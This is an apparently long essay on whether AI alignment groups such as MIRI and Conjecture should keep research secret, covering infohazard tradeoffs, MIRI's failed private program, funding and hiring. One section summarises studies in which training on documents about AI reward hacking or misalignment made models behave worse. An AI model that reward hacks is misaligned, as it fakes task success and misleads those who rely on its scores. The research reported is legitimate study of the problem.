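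In 2023 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan knew of no such design that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Some companies have since adopted the approach. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4, both from 2025, combine Mamba-type layers with attention, so they need less computation to process long texts. They were not the most capable models of their time, and the leading companies don't disclose their architectures, so the effect on the most powerful systems is unknown.

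Many researchers outside alignment hope that interpretability research will lead to better models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that studies of attention have led to "numerous fundamental improvements" in models, and he wants more methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. An alignment group that withholds a finding of this kind should expect others to be looking for it deliberately.

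### Which interpretability results to publish

H3 was one reason Chan and Marius Hobbhahn examined in 2023 whether to publish interpretability research. Two architecture papers had induction heads as a core motivation, which their authors confirmed to the pair. But Chan and Hobbhahn knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable.

Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there was no general answer and recommended weighing how much each result helps alignment against how much it helps capabilities. They advised showing the riskiest results to a few trusted people first and publishing the safe ones widely. They thought basic discoveries about how networks work needed the most care, and that another example of a known type of mechanism carried very little risk. They also ranked venues by how many capabilities researchers would read them, from a private document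 through the Alignment Forum and arXiv to a conference.

They suspected that interpretability research becomes dangerous at the same point that it becomes useful. If so, it may have done no harm up to 2023 only because the tools were still weak. One researcher they consulted thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, and expected that level of understanding to bring massive gains in capabilities. Neel Nanda, who was less worried, thought that barriers to sharing would be toxic for a young academic field, and that if a result would be harmful to publish, the researchers should probably have worked on something else.

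Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. One commenter thought this made publishing good for alignment's relative progress, while another thought it made publishing bad, because the larger group would exploit any idea useful to both. The first view seems right for ordinary results, since a field with thousands of ideas gains little from one more. But if an idea could cut the cost of training tenfold, having thousands of people ready to use it makes publication more dangerous.

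Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few publications to have most of the impact, whether good or bad. Publishing five minor findings safely therefore doesn't show that publishing a major one will be safe.

### Weighing the time gained against the time lost

Researchers can compare the benefit and the harm by measuring both in days. Suppose that a published result has probability *p* of helping capabilities researchers, and that this would bring dangerous AI *d* days closer. It also has probability *q* of helping alignment researchers, who would then finish their work *s* days sooner. Publishing is worthwhile if

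*q* × *s* > *p* × *d*.

Both *d* and *s* are measured in calendar days, relative to what would happen if the authors kept the result private. Saving one person a month of work does not bring the whole field a month closer to its goal.

The numbers in this example are invented. An interpretability team finds a simple way to trace how a network stores facts. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that other alignment researchers will use the method, which would save 20 of them a month each. In a field of 600 people who divide the work evenly, 20 months of labor is about one day of work by the whole field, so the expected gain is half a day. The team also sees a 1 percent chance that the method leads to a more efficient architecture and brings dangerous AI 30 days closer. That is an expected loss of 0.3 days, which is smaller than the expected gain, so the team should publish.

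| Chance of helping capabilities (*p*) | Expected days lost | Expected days gained | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3% | 0.9 | 0.5 | No |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.5 | No |

*Invented numbers, with all other inputs held fixed*

The answer changes at about a 1.7 percent chance of a new architecture that greatly increases capabilities. The team can probably estimate the benefit to within a factor of two or three, because it knows many of the people who would use the method. But it has very little basis for telling a 1 percent chance of a new architecture from a 3 percent chance. The answer therefore depends on the estimate the team is least sure of, and searching the literature and running a small private test are worthwhile mainly because they can narrow it down.

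The harm from publishing an idea also depends on how soon someone else would have it. If another laboratory would find a new architecture three months later, publication can bring that architecture forward by three months at most, and dangerous AI usually by much less.

Others seem to find withheld ideas before long. According to Ngo, the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, over a year before it became mainstream. Janus did not publicize it widely, apparently for fear of speeding up capabilities. A commenter from ACS, a small alignment research group, recalled that in early 2023 its members discussed how much language models would gain from space to think and from better software for running them as agents. They wrote nothing about it and worked on theory instead. Companies built both within about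 two years. The silence may have delayed them slightly, but nobody can tell by how much.

### If powerful AI is near

MIRI's insights would have been less dangerous to release if deep learning had already been close to AGI, but in 2018 Soares wouldn't bet that it was. That bet looks much better in December 2026, because deep learning has kept improving and AI now does some of the research.

PostTrainBench tests how much an AI agent can improve an existing open model through post-training, the stage of development that includes RLHF. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 percent and that the best system in March 2026 scored 23.2 percent. By August, a system called Locus, which runs on Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7 percent. Given more computing power, Locus trained versions of a small Qwen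 model that together beat the version Qwen's developers had tuned. Improving an existing model is still much easier than inventing a new way to train a frontier model, but the top score more than quadrupled in under a year, which suggests that AI will soon do more of the harder work too.

Ngo reports that several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility of an imminent feedback loop in which AI keeps improving its own software without more hardware. Ngo doesn't expect this himself.

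Shorter AGI timelines weaken the case for keeping most of MIRI's research secret. A concept from agent foundations that would need ten years and several more ideas to become dangerous probably won't speed up the first AGI. It could still help the people trying to align that system, but only if they can read it. MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent was more worrying in principle, but the project had largely failed by 2020.

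That argument does not apply to techniques that work on today's networks, because companies can use them immediately. So far, such practical work has advanced capabilities more than fundamental insights have, contrary to what the commenter rk suggested in 2018. RLHF helped make ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million users two months after launch, while logical induction has had no comparable effect on how companies build AI. Conjecture therefore had better reason than MIRI to keep some research secret in 2022, because its staff experimented on the kind of model that companies were about to sell.

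Automated research also makes Soares's original worry harder to dismiss. People can take years to find the uses of an insight, partly because they are slow to read, understand and combine ideas. AI agents that can search the whole literature and run hundreds of experiments may exploit an obscure paper much sooner. They will also come up with many ideas on their own, so publishing an ordinary result is probably safer than it was in 2018, but publishing a rare insight that they would be unlikely to reach themselves may be more dangerous.

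### Alignment writing as training data

AI companies train language models on public text, including alignment papers and forum posts. A model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving their makers might learn to behave that way. This would be a reason to withhold some writing even if it contained nothing useful to capabilities researchers. Hobbhahn and Chan mentioned in 2023 that future AIs might read alignment research, but they considered this much less important than the research's effect on capabilities.

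Experiments since then show that such writing can change how models behave. In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack, which means getting a high score on a task without really doing it. The models became more likely to reward hack, even though the documents only discussed the behavior and didn't demonstrate it. Further training like that used on commercial models removed the most severe behavior.

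A year later, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the effect at an earlier stage of training in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about how AI behaves. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training reduced these differences but didn't remove them. The models were much smaller than commercial ones. Both teams also deliberately used large amounts of synthetic documents, so a single forum post should matter far less.

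The results support writing more about AI that behaves well at least as much as they support publishing less. Novels and news stories would still describe rebellious machines even if every alignment researcher stopped publishing. Developers can also filter their training data, and authors can label pages they want left out. If developers respect the labels, the research can stay public without being used to train models.

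## Did secrecy help MIRI's research?

In 2018 Soares predicted that keeping results internal would bring "a significant net speed-up to our research progress." He expected the gains from freer thinking and less writing to outweigh the loss of feedback and collaboration. He didn't say how to measure the speed-up or when to expect it.

The prediction was that secrecy would make research faster, so a failed project doesn't refute it. A team working in private could find out sooner that its idea doesn't work. A proper test would need the same people to run the same project twice, once in private and once in the open. The available evidence is much weaker, and consists of MIRI's own progress reports, the research it published in the same years, and what former staff remember.

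### The program MIRI kept private

MIRI's new program, which began in 2017, was mainly a search for an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent trains a neural network by making a huge number of small changes to its internal values, each of which slightly reduces its errors. The result is a network that nobody designed in detail or fully understands, whereas MIRI wanted systems that people could understand from the start.

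The staff also looked for parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition." Early AI programs were transparent in one sense, because people could read their hand-written rules, but the programs usually failed outside a narrow domain. MIRI wanted systems that people could read without going back to hand-written rules. In a third line of work, its engineers built software to experiment with alignment problems deeper than any researchers had tested on a computer before. Soares didn't name these problems.

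MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language in which a function normally gives the same output for the same input. Before a Haskell program runs, the compiler checks what type of value each part takes and returns. Type theory, the mathematics behind these checks, can describe a program's behavior in much more detail. In some languages, a programmer can define the type "sorted list," and the compiler will reject a sorting function that lacks a proof that its output is always sorted. This approach suited researchers who wanted to reason about a system before running it. MIRI also hired Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer, to work on languages that were both reliable and efficient.

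The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work around 2015. Soares said the work approached the same confusions as agent foundations from new angles. Agent foundations had depended on a rare sort of mathematician, but MIRI thought good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work.

Later disclosures add very little. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), Shlegeris said that his nondisclosed work involved various kinds of mathematics and implementation. Nobody who worked on the program appears to have published a technical account of it since.

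### From high hopes to "largely failed"

When Soares announced the policy, he wrote that nobody involved expected the research to fail soon. Some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually provide a way to work on every basic alignment problem.

In May 2019 MIRI called the previous year's progress "steady and significant" and said it matched the group's high expectations. Progress was still much slower than MIRI would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

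By December 2019 Soares was less satisfied. In MIRI's fundraising post he reported "steady progress" but said it had been slower than expected. He and his colleagues would study a difficulty for hours, realize that they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away less confused. For example, they might notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all called for order theory, the mathematics of how things rank above or below one another. But he had spent more time than he expected on repairing his own frameworks, and he was disappointed not to have more exciting results, though he thought they would come reasonably soon.

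Soares wrote in MIRI (2020) that the undisclosed research project had "largely failed," by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Some of the staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory, and MIRI supported the program on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022.

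Soares felt less confused each week, but this turned out to be a poor guide to whether the project would succeed. An outside critic might have asked him what he could now build or prove that he couldn't a year earlier. The feeling may still have been accurate, because he may have come to understand that the approach wouldn't work.

The slow pace is weak evidence against his prediction about secrecy. He already believed the policy would help when he formed his expectations, and the research fell short of them. But he may simply have underestimated how long software takes to build, as most people do.

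### Three explanations for the failure

Soares was unsure why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the theory might have been wrong. Secrecy could have contributed in each case, but each could also have happened without it.

| Soares's possible explanation | How secrecy could have contributed | Why it might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
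| MIRI carried out the project badly | Outside engineers couldn't suggest better designs | Open software projects often go badly too |
| The problem was too hard | Fewer people could work on it | A larger group might also have failed |
| The theory was flawed | Outside critics couldn't look for the flaw | Few outsiders knew enough to find it |

The research was likely to fail with or without secrecy, so its failure is weak evidence about whether secrecy helped. Suppose a project this ambitious fails 80 percent of the time if secrecy makes no difference and 70 percent of the time if secrecy helps. Someone who started with even odds on the two possibilities should, after seeing the project fail, lower the chance that secrecy helped from 50 percent to about 47 percent, which is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8). These numbers are invented, but the change stays small as long as failure was likely in both cases.

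MIRI's 2020 update gives a better reason to doubt the original prediction. In 2018 Soares's main evidence was that researchers thought more freely at closed retreats. In 2020 MIRI again noted that small retreats seemed to produce unusually good conversations, but this time it credited much of their energy to novelty and a fixed end date. Many of its researchers also lived together in quiet rural areas during the pandemic, and they reported faster research and shorter feedback cycles. MIRI didn't mention secrecy in explaining either effect. If company, quiet and a break from routine help research, they may explain much of what Soares attributed to privacy.

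### MIRI's public research in the same years

MIRI published three substantial pieces of theory while the private program was running:

- *Embedded Agency*, by Garrabrant and Demski, sets out the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world.
- Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe a situation as a set of choices an agent could make and a set of ways its environment could be, without assuming that there is only one correct place to draw the line between them.
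- Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to learn and make decisions when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

MIRI considered the last two its most interesting public work of 2020.

Evan Hubinger, who described his exemption from the policy in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (Hubinger, 2019), also worked openly. In 2020 he wrote an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and mentored two newer researchers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, who published their own work. Mentoring outsiders this way would have been very difficult on a secret project.

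Unlike its private program, MIRI's public research left results that others can read and use. This difference is only weak evidence that openness worked better.

MIRI's public and private projects were very different. A mathematician can develop a framework like Cartesian frames with a few colleagues and a whiteboard, whereas the private program needed a lot of software before its staff could test anything. MIRI's leaders also had their greatest hopes for the private work and gave it most of their attention. If they chose the harder problem for the private program, they should have expected it to fail more often.

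MIRI also judged its private and public research by different standards. Soares gave up on the private program because he no longer thought it could lead to an AGI built on alignable foundations, but nobody dropped infra-Bayesianism, which was public, for that reason in 2020. By the same standard, MIRI's public theory hasn't succeeded either. In early 2024 MIRI wrote that the field, including its own research, had made little progress relative to what was needed.

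The publications also don't show everything MIRI did outside the main program. Most of its other research was nondisclosed by default too, and MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the whole. If a private project had produced an excellent result that looked dangerous, MIRI would not have published it.

Garrabrant's forecasts for 2018 could have been a better test because he made them in advance. He scored progress in five areas on a scale where 1 meant limited, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

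| Research area | Forecast | Published progress |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent models a world larger than itself | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent can trust a successor or helper | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping an agent's parts from working against each other | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

*Garrabrant's forecasts and scores for MIRI's 2018 research*

Published progress fell short of the forecast in three areas and exceeded it in none. But because MIRI had kept so much of the year's research private, we can't tell whether it had discovered less or only published less. MIRI said the scores were not a good measure of its overall progress. It could have fixed this by having Garrabrant score the private results too and publishing only the scores. Instead it stopped making the forecasts, which were the only public measure of its progress that it had set in advance.

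In May 2019 MIRI still described Soares's paper on tiling agents as forthcoming, but its updates of December 2019 and December 2020 don't mention it.

### What former staff say about secrecy

Jessica Taylor's account covers only the beginning of the secret work, because she left MIRI in mid-2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalled that many colleagues had secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. She also said that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that public discussion would bring it sooner. Discouraging such posts would be a much broader restriction than keeping research results private.

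One of Taylor's colleagues at MIRI agreed that it had become more secretive, but didn't recall ever being forbidden to know in broad terms what somebody else was working on. Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it, but had misunderstood him in places. He said the colleague's account more or less matched his own memory.

Taylor went further in a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021). She thought MIRI had put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace. She also argued that the policy hid the information researchers needed to judge whether secrecy was necessary. She pointed out that secret knowledge can still be tested, since mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries used theirs to win public contests. MIRI's leaders never did anything comparable to what Niccolò Tartaglia did in 1535, when he beat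 a rival by solving all thirty of the cubic equations the rival had set him and kept his method to himself.

In a comment on this essay, Soares wrote that many of Taylor's claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted." He remembered that several researchers had wanted to do closed work, and that the staff then argued at length about how much each project could hide. They agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and direction private, but had more trouble deciding whether the list of participants could be secret too. He told people to come to him if they had trouble, because he wanted them to stop debating these questions and get back to research. Taylor still remembered hearing at a meeting that there was a rule against asking. She said she had complained about it and that it might have been changed.

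The two versions differ on whether there was a firm rule, but in both, researchers spent time working out who was allowed to know what. Soares listed such overhead as a drawback of the policy in 2018, and in these accounts it was already slowing people down before the policy was public.

In the same thread, Taylor said that MIRI had produced many fewer good publications since 2017 and that she didn't believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. The number of publications is easy to check, but a secrecy policy would have reduced it even if the research had improved. Her opinion of the private work is less useful because most of that work happened after she left.

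Abram Demski is a better witness on the policy's effects, because he was at MIRI when it announced the policy and stayed until 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this "slows down the research significantly," though he knew that some people at MIRI disagreed. He also wrote that the staff had always assumed something would happen if they made a good enough discovery, but it was never clear to him what. He was somewhat burned out on highly secretive work, but he still thought some research should be secret, by which he roughly meant dangerous work on AI capabilities.

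Demski's account is the most direct evidence against Soares's prediction, and Demski did well-regarded public research at MIRI. But it is one person's impression, and Demski gave no examples of projects that secrecy had slowed.

Thomas Kwa joined a MIRI team that began work in September 2022, after the main program had ended. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, he explained that the team had shared so little because its members thought Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. They worried that if they talked freely to other alignment researchers, it might spread among them and eventually reach OpenAI. Kwa came to believe that the team hadn't had enough evidence for this and "should have shared more."

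When a commenter asked how anyone could believe such a thing, Kwa gave some very rough numbers. He now saw a 15 percent chance that the way of thinking would help capabilities. If it would, he put the chance of its spreading at 15 percent if the team was careful and 50 percent if it talked to lots of people without publishing. Multiplied together, these give a risk of about 2 percent with care and 7.5 percent without, so being careful lowered the risk by about five percentage points. The team's silence depended heavily on the first estimate, which Kwa would earlier have put at 45 percent, making the benefit of caution three times as large.

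Soares answered that the team had misunderstood both his views and its obligations. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities if he put his mind to it, but he wasn't confident that any of them would work. He said he had made the confidentiality agreement with Vivek Hebbar, one of the team's members, and the others were supposed to follow Hebbar's judgment, not Soares's. He had tried to tell them this, perhaps without success. If he's right, the researchers followed stricter rules than anyone had intended. That is an easy mistake to make with secrets, because sharing too much may do permanent harm and people rarely complain when a researcher shares too little.

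These accounts lean toward criticism, as we should expect even if the policy had worked fairly well. People who leave an organization unhappy have more reason to write about it, and someone who had a valuable idea because of secrecy may be unable to describe it. Supporters could still have said in general terms that the policy helped them after 2018, but the main testimony in its favor remains Soares's early reports from closed retreats.

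### MIRI's course after 2020

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan but didn't find a technical one that its leaders believed in. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. After ChatGPT, the public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected, so an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development looked less hopeless to MIRI.

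Later that year MIRI closed its agent foundations team, which had produced most of its best-known public theory. Demski lost his job but decided to continue the research, focusing mainly on tiling agents. He planned to work more openly and began holding some of his research calls in public.

MIRI's new priorities required it to publish, because it couldn't persuade governments to adopt a treaty without explaining the reasoning behind it. Since 2024 its technical governance team has written papers on subjects such as how countries could verify each other's compliance with an agreement. Peter Barnett, who had been on Kwa's team, co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which the governance team released in 2025. Later that year the team published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. By 2026 most of MIRI's work was meant for the public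 or for policymakers.

MIRI doesn't appear to have released the technical details of the 2017 program. It may have good reasons, since Soares still had some hope for the theory in 2020, and an organization that wants to halt AI development would be foolish to publish a promising new way to build AI. But MIRI could probably explain what went wrong without sharing the code or the most sensitive ideas. For example, it could say whether the staff ever got an alternative to gradient descent working on a small problem, and whether they gave up because the theory was flawed or because the software took too long. Researchers who want to try something similar still can't find out why the staff gave up.

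## Could outsiders judge, fund and join closed research?

Donors, job applicants and critics mostly judge a research group by reading what it has published. When a group withholds its best work, they have to rely on its staff's reputation and on what the staff tell them. MIRI foresaw this in 2018 and accepted it as a drawback of keeping results internal.

When a group says its work is too dangerous to show, donors can't easily tell whether it is right, has found nothing, or has persuaded itself that ordinary ideas are exciting secrets. But if donors refuse to fund secret work, researchers who need money have a reason to reveal dangerous results.

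### A donor who stopped giving

One donor, who published a yearly comparison of AI safety charities, grappled with this problem from 2018 to 2021. He had given to MIRI for many years, had friends there, and thought its research was groundbreaking and unlikely to be done by anyone else. In December 2018, a month after MIRI announced its policy, he wrote that he could not in good faith donate that year because MIRI disclosed so little. He also mentioned its large budget and reserves. He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which published a great deal.

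He accepted much of MIRI's reasoning and didn't want donors to push researchers into releasing work too early. But he worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to people who might otherwise join it. He made the same decision in 2019, and in 2020 he still found MIRI very difficult to evaluate. By the time he wrote his review of 2021, he knew that the main private program had failed, but he wrote that this hardly changed his opinion because he had never given MIRI much credit for research he couldn't see.

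One reader, whose own research MIRI funded, argued that a donor can judge a group by its public output alone and treat its private research as overhead, and he did roughly this himself. This approach works for a group that keeps only a little of its research private, but MIRI's leaders had the highest hopes for their private research. A donor who gives that research no value will make the same decision whether it is brilliant or worthless.

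Another reader doubted that outsiders had lost much, because few had checked MIRI's research when it was open. Most academics had no interest in it, and alignment researchers who did read it, such as Paul Christiano, mostly said they didn't see why it would work. That is a fair description of MIRI's readership, but one favorable reader had made a big difference to its funding.

### Open Philanthropy before and after the policy

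In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked academics and its own advisers to review MIRI's papers. The reviewers were not impressed, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. In 2017 an Open Philanthropy program officer still put the chance that MIRI's main line of theory would be very helpful at around 10 percent. But by then a leading machine-learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction paper very favorably, and Open Philanthropy cited that review when it raised its support to $1.25 million a year.

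After November 2018, MIRI's main program produced no such paper for a stranger to review. Open Philanthropy still awarded MIRI two-year grants of about $2.65 million in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020, the second being its largest grant to MIRI up to then. It explained both grants briefly, saying that it saw the pros and cons much as it had before. It set the amounts by combining the judgments of a committee that advised it on grants to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

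These explanations didn't describe any review of the private research. Committee members may have learned more in conversation, but a smaller donor who wanted to follow Open Philanthropy's lead couldn't tell whether the committee had seen good results or simply trusted the people at MIRI.

### MIRI's income under the policy

MIRI opened its 2018 fundraiser within days of announcing the policy. According to MIRI (2018), 345 donors gave $946,981, which passed the first target of $500,000 but missed the second of $1.2 million. The total was more than its 2015 summer drive raised, but over 60 percent less than the roughly $2.5 million that more than 300 donors gave in December 2017.

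Cryptocurrency prices probably explain most of that drop. They were near a peak during the 2017 drive, when some of MIRI's supporters had become very rich on paper. MIRI reported that its total income for the whole of 2018 fell by 12 percent. Gifts of cryptocurrency fell by $1.2 million, from 42 to 23 percent of the total. Since the total fell by only about $0.7 million, other gifts must have risen by roughly $0.5 million.

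The number of new donors fell by 27 percent in 2018, but this is weak evidence of a reaction to secrecy because the policy was public for less than six weeks of that year. Several matching campaigns, in which another donor adds to each gift, also make the fundraiser hard to compare with earlier ones.

By 2020 MIRI depended on a different mix of donors. That December it reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival), and about $1.1 million from everyone else.

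| Source | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1.4 million (27%) | $4.38 million (69%) |
| All other donors | $3.7 million (73%) | $2.0 million (31%) |

*MIRI's income by source, with 2020 figures as reported that December*

This would fit with small donors losing confidence while a large one with better access kept its trust. But MIRI held no formal fundraiser in 2020, because its plans were unsettled and it already had strong support. Small donors may have given less because nobody asked them, or because they saw Open Philanthropy's grants and thought their own money would do more elsewhere.

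In 2021, less than six months after announcing that its main program had largely failed, MIRI received several large gifts of cryptocurrency, including one of about $15.6 million from an anonymous investor. Its reserves grew from about $13 million at the end of 2020 to about $30 million a year later, enough to operate for roughly five years. MIRI could raise this money despite its secrecy because a few rich supporters trusted its leaders. With these reserves, it also had little financial reason to satisfy donors who wanted to see more of its work.

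### Hiring for work that applicants couldn't see

MIRI wanted to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. When it reviewed 2018 the following spring, it had added three. It thought six to eight was most likely, though nine or ten still seemed possible.

MIRI assessed people without showing them its private research by watching them work on other things. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and programmers and paid all their expenses. Participants discussed AI risk, learned about work at MIRI and other safety groups, and practiced CFAR's reasoning techniques. One joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI also took nine interns for an average of two and a half months, and raised intern pay to compete for engineers. It was interested in hiring three of the interns and had made offers to two.

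MIRI learned a lot about the applicants this way, but they learned much less about the research. A programmer at a workshop could find out whether she liked the staff and how well they argued about published problems, but she had to take their word that the secret program was worth leaving a good job for.

We can't tell how much this slowed hiring. Good programmers near San Francisco have many well-paid alternatives, and MIRI was already hiring more slowly than it had hoped before most applicants had heard of the policy. Interest in its public work was growing. More than 170 people applied for 30 places on a summer program that it ran with CFAR in 2018, up from 50 applicants for 20 places in 2017, and the participants finished by posting many new analyses online. MIRI and these people could judge each other by the research they had shared. But the applications came before the policy was announced,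 so their number doesn't measure its effect.

Secrecy probably affected who joined as well as how many. People who accept a job without seeing the research are likely to trust the organization's leaders already, which makes them less likely to say the whole approach is mistaken. Joining was also riskier for them. When the program failed, most of MIRI's engineers left, probably with little work from those years they could show another employer.

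### Conjecture's attempt to win over funders

Conjecture showed potential funders more than it showed the public. It spent months making its research easier for them to follow, and later regretted doing so. According to its retrospective, dealing with the main alignment funders also took far longer than Conjecture had expected, and used up time that senior staff could have spent on research.

In August 2022, Conjecture discussed its strategy in a private channel with about 15 regrantors (people authorized to make grants on a fund's behalf) and the team of the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's money. Conjecture later described these conversations as a deeper audit than almost any other alignment organization had gone through.

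The audit, if it was one, didn't bring in enough money. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* says Conjecture tried to raise a large round from investors connected with effective altruism, largely failed, and turned to venture capital. Conjecture said alignment funders didn't have enough money for its plans. Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed in November 2022, which made money scarcer. But funders may also have understood the plans and disliked them. If so, the audit worked, because it is meant to let funders say no for good reasons.

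Conjecture believed that this also reduced its privacy. It accused its two anonymous critics of drawing on these private discussions, and thought that either someone had leaked them or one of the critics had taken part. The critics removed two details that might have come from the discussions. Conjecture's own formula for secrets suggests that a leak would not have been surprising. If 15 people are each 99 percent reliable, the chance that at least one talks is 14 percent, and if they are each 95 percent reliable, it is 54 percent.

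The critics couldn't judge cognitive emulation, by then Conjecture's main project, because the company was withholding the details. From what was public, they thought it would take enormous effort and talent, so they wanted to know how Conjecture planned to carry it out. Conjecture complained that the critique didn't engage with its current direction. It offered to publish the August discussions and to debate anyone in public, but not to show anyone the technical plan.

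People who can't judge a group's research tend to judge its leaders instead. The critics reported complaints about how Leahy had presented the company to funders and government officials. Their sources had asked for confidentiality, so readers couldn't check the complaints and Conjecture had little way to answer them.

The critics also advised people not to work at Conjecture. Marius Hobbhahn objected at first that such advice needs extremely strong evidence, which outsiders didn't have. Rohin Shah persuaded him that it should need no more evidence than advice to take the job. That seems right, particularly for a secretive employer, because outsiders will rarely have strong evidence for or against working there. Under Hobbhahn's original standard, applicants would hear mostly from the employer's supporters.

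### One person with the whole picture

As coordinator of the secrecy rules, Leahy was the only person at Conjecture who could see every project. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* warned that this would make it harder for employees to criticize the company's strategy or to know whether their work was adding to the danger from AI. The critics weren't sure how serious this was in practice, because they didn't know how much Conjecture kept from its staff.

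Employees can be an important check on an AI company, but only on projects they know about. Google gave up Project Maven, a military AI contract, after its staff protested, and some researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was adding to the risk.

Outsiders couldn't rely on the secrecy policy either. As the critics understood it, Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn the policy. The critics proposed that an outside board take over the company's voting shares if, for example, AGI seemed imminent. Such a board would be of little use unless its members could see the secret projects, and the proposal didn't mention giving them access.

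A less risky improvement would have been to give one other person full access, as a reader of the policy had suggested. If that person were 99 percent reliable, each secret would be only about one percentage point more likely to leak.

### Trusted reviewers

In 2018 the donor who had stopped giving to MIRI suggested that its largest donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. He saw no sign that MIRI was doing this. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* similarly suggested that a few trusted alignment researchers could review the work on cognitive emulation.

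Neither organization appears to have let outsiders review its private research and publish a verdict on it. Conjecture's August discussions came closest, but they were about strategy, and nobody published a verdict afterward. Conjecture also asked outside researchers to check before release whether material was safe to publish, not whether the research was any good.

Open Philanthropy's outside review of logical induction is a better model. The funder, not MIRI, chose the reviewer and made the reviewer's conclusions public. A similar review of secret research would be fairly safe if few people took part. Suppose that ten people know about a project and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping it secret. Adding three equally reliable reviewers raises the chance of a leak from 9.6 to about 12 percent. That added risk seems reasonable in exchange for an independent opinion on a program costing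 millions of dollars a year, as long as the reviewers are free to publish an unfavorable one.

### Late releases and bare summaries

MIRI and Conjecture could also have released their results after a fixed delay. With a two-year delay, donors at the end of 2020 could have read MIRI's 2018 research and compared it with MIRI's favorable report on that year's progress. They still couldn't have checked the latest work, but they could have used the comparison to judge how far to trust MIRI's account of it.

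Neither organization set such a date. The same donor knew of a result that MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish for similar reasons. As far as he knew, it was still unpublished eight years later, and he wondered whether anyone remembered it.

MIRI published summaries of the secret program's progress without explaining its methods. The donor gave little weight to the 2019 report of slow progress, because he thought such reports mostly reflect how keen each organization is to sell itself. Another reader found the report reassuring, since a group that wanted to mislead people would have said everything was going well. Without these reports, he wrote, people might make plans around MIRI for five years and only then learn that its staff had long thought the research was doomed.

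A year later MIRI announced that the program had largely failed. The summaries had given readers some warning, and MIRI told them the outcome while it still mattered to donors. But bad news is easy to believe without seeing the details, because an organization has little reason to invent it. If MIRI had announced a success and kept the method secret, donors could not have checked the claim any better than they could in 2018.

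## Did ideas published only as posts reach the wider field?

In November 2022 Conjecture reviewed its first eight months and concluded that most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem." Its research hadn't produced new methods for making neural networks more interpretable. Its work on the philosophy of alignment had mostly pointed to the hard part of the problem without solving any of it. Refine, its incubator, had taught five participants a lot about the field but hadn't produced the radically different research agendas it was meant to. Conjecture was proud of the software it had built for running large models, but saw it only as a means to an end.

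Conjecture deliberately used a high standard, wanting results that would make people say "woah, that really works." It also said that its interpretability team was writing up several interesting results. Three weeks later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge (who later criticized strong infohazard norms) posted an unfinished report on sparse autoencoders. The report became Conjecture's most influential research.

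### What the December 2022 post tested

A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to know what each number stands for, but many of the numbers respond to several unrelated things. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

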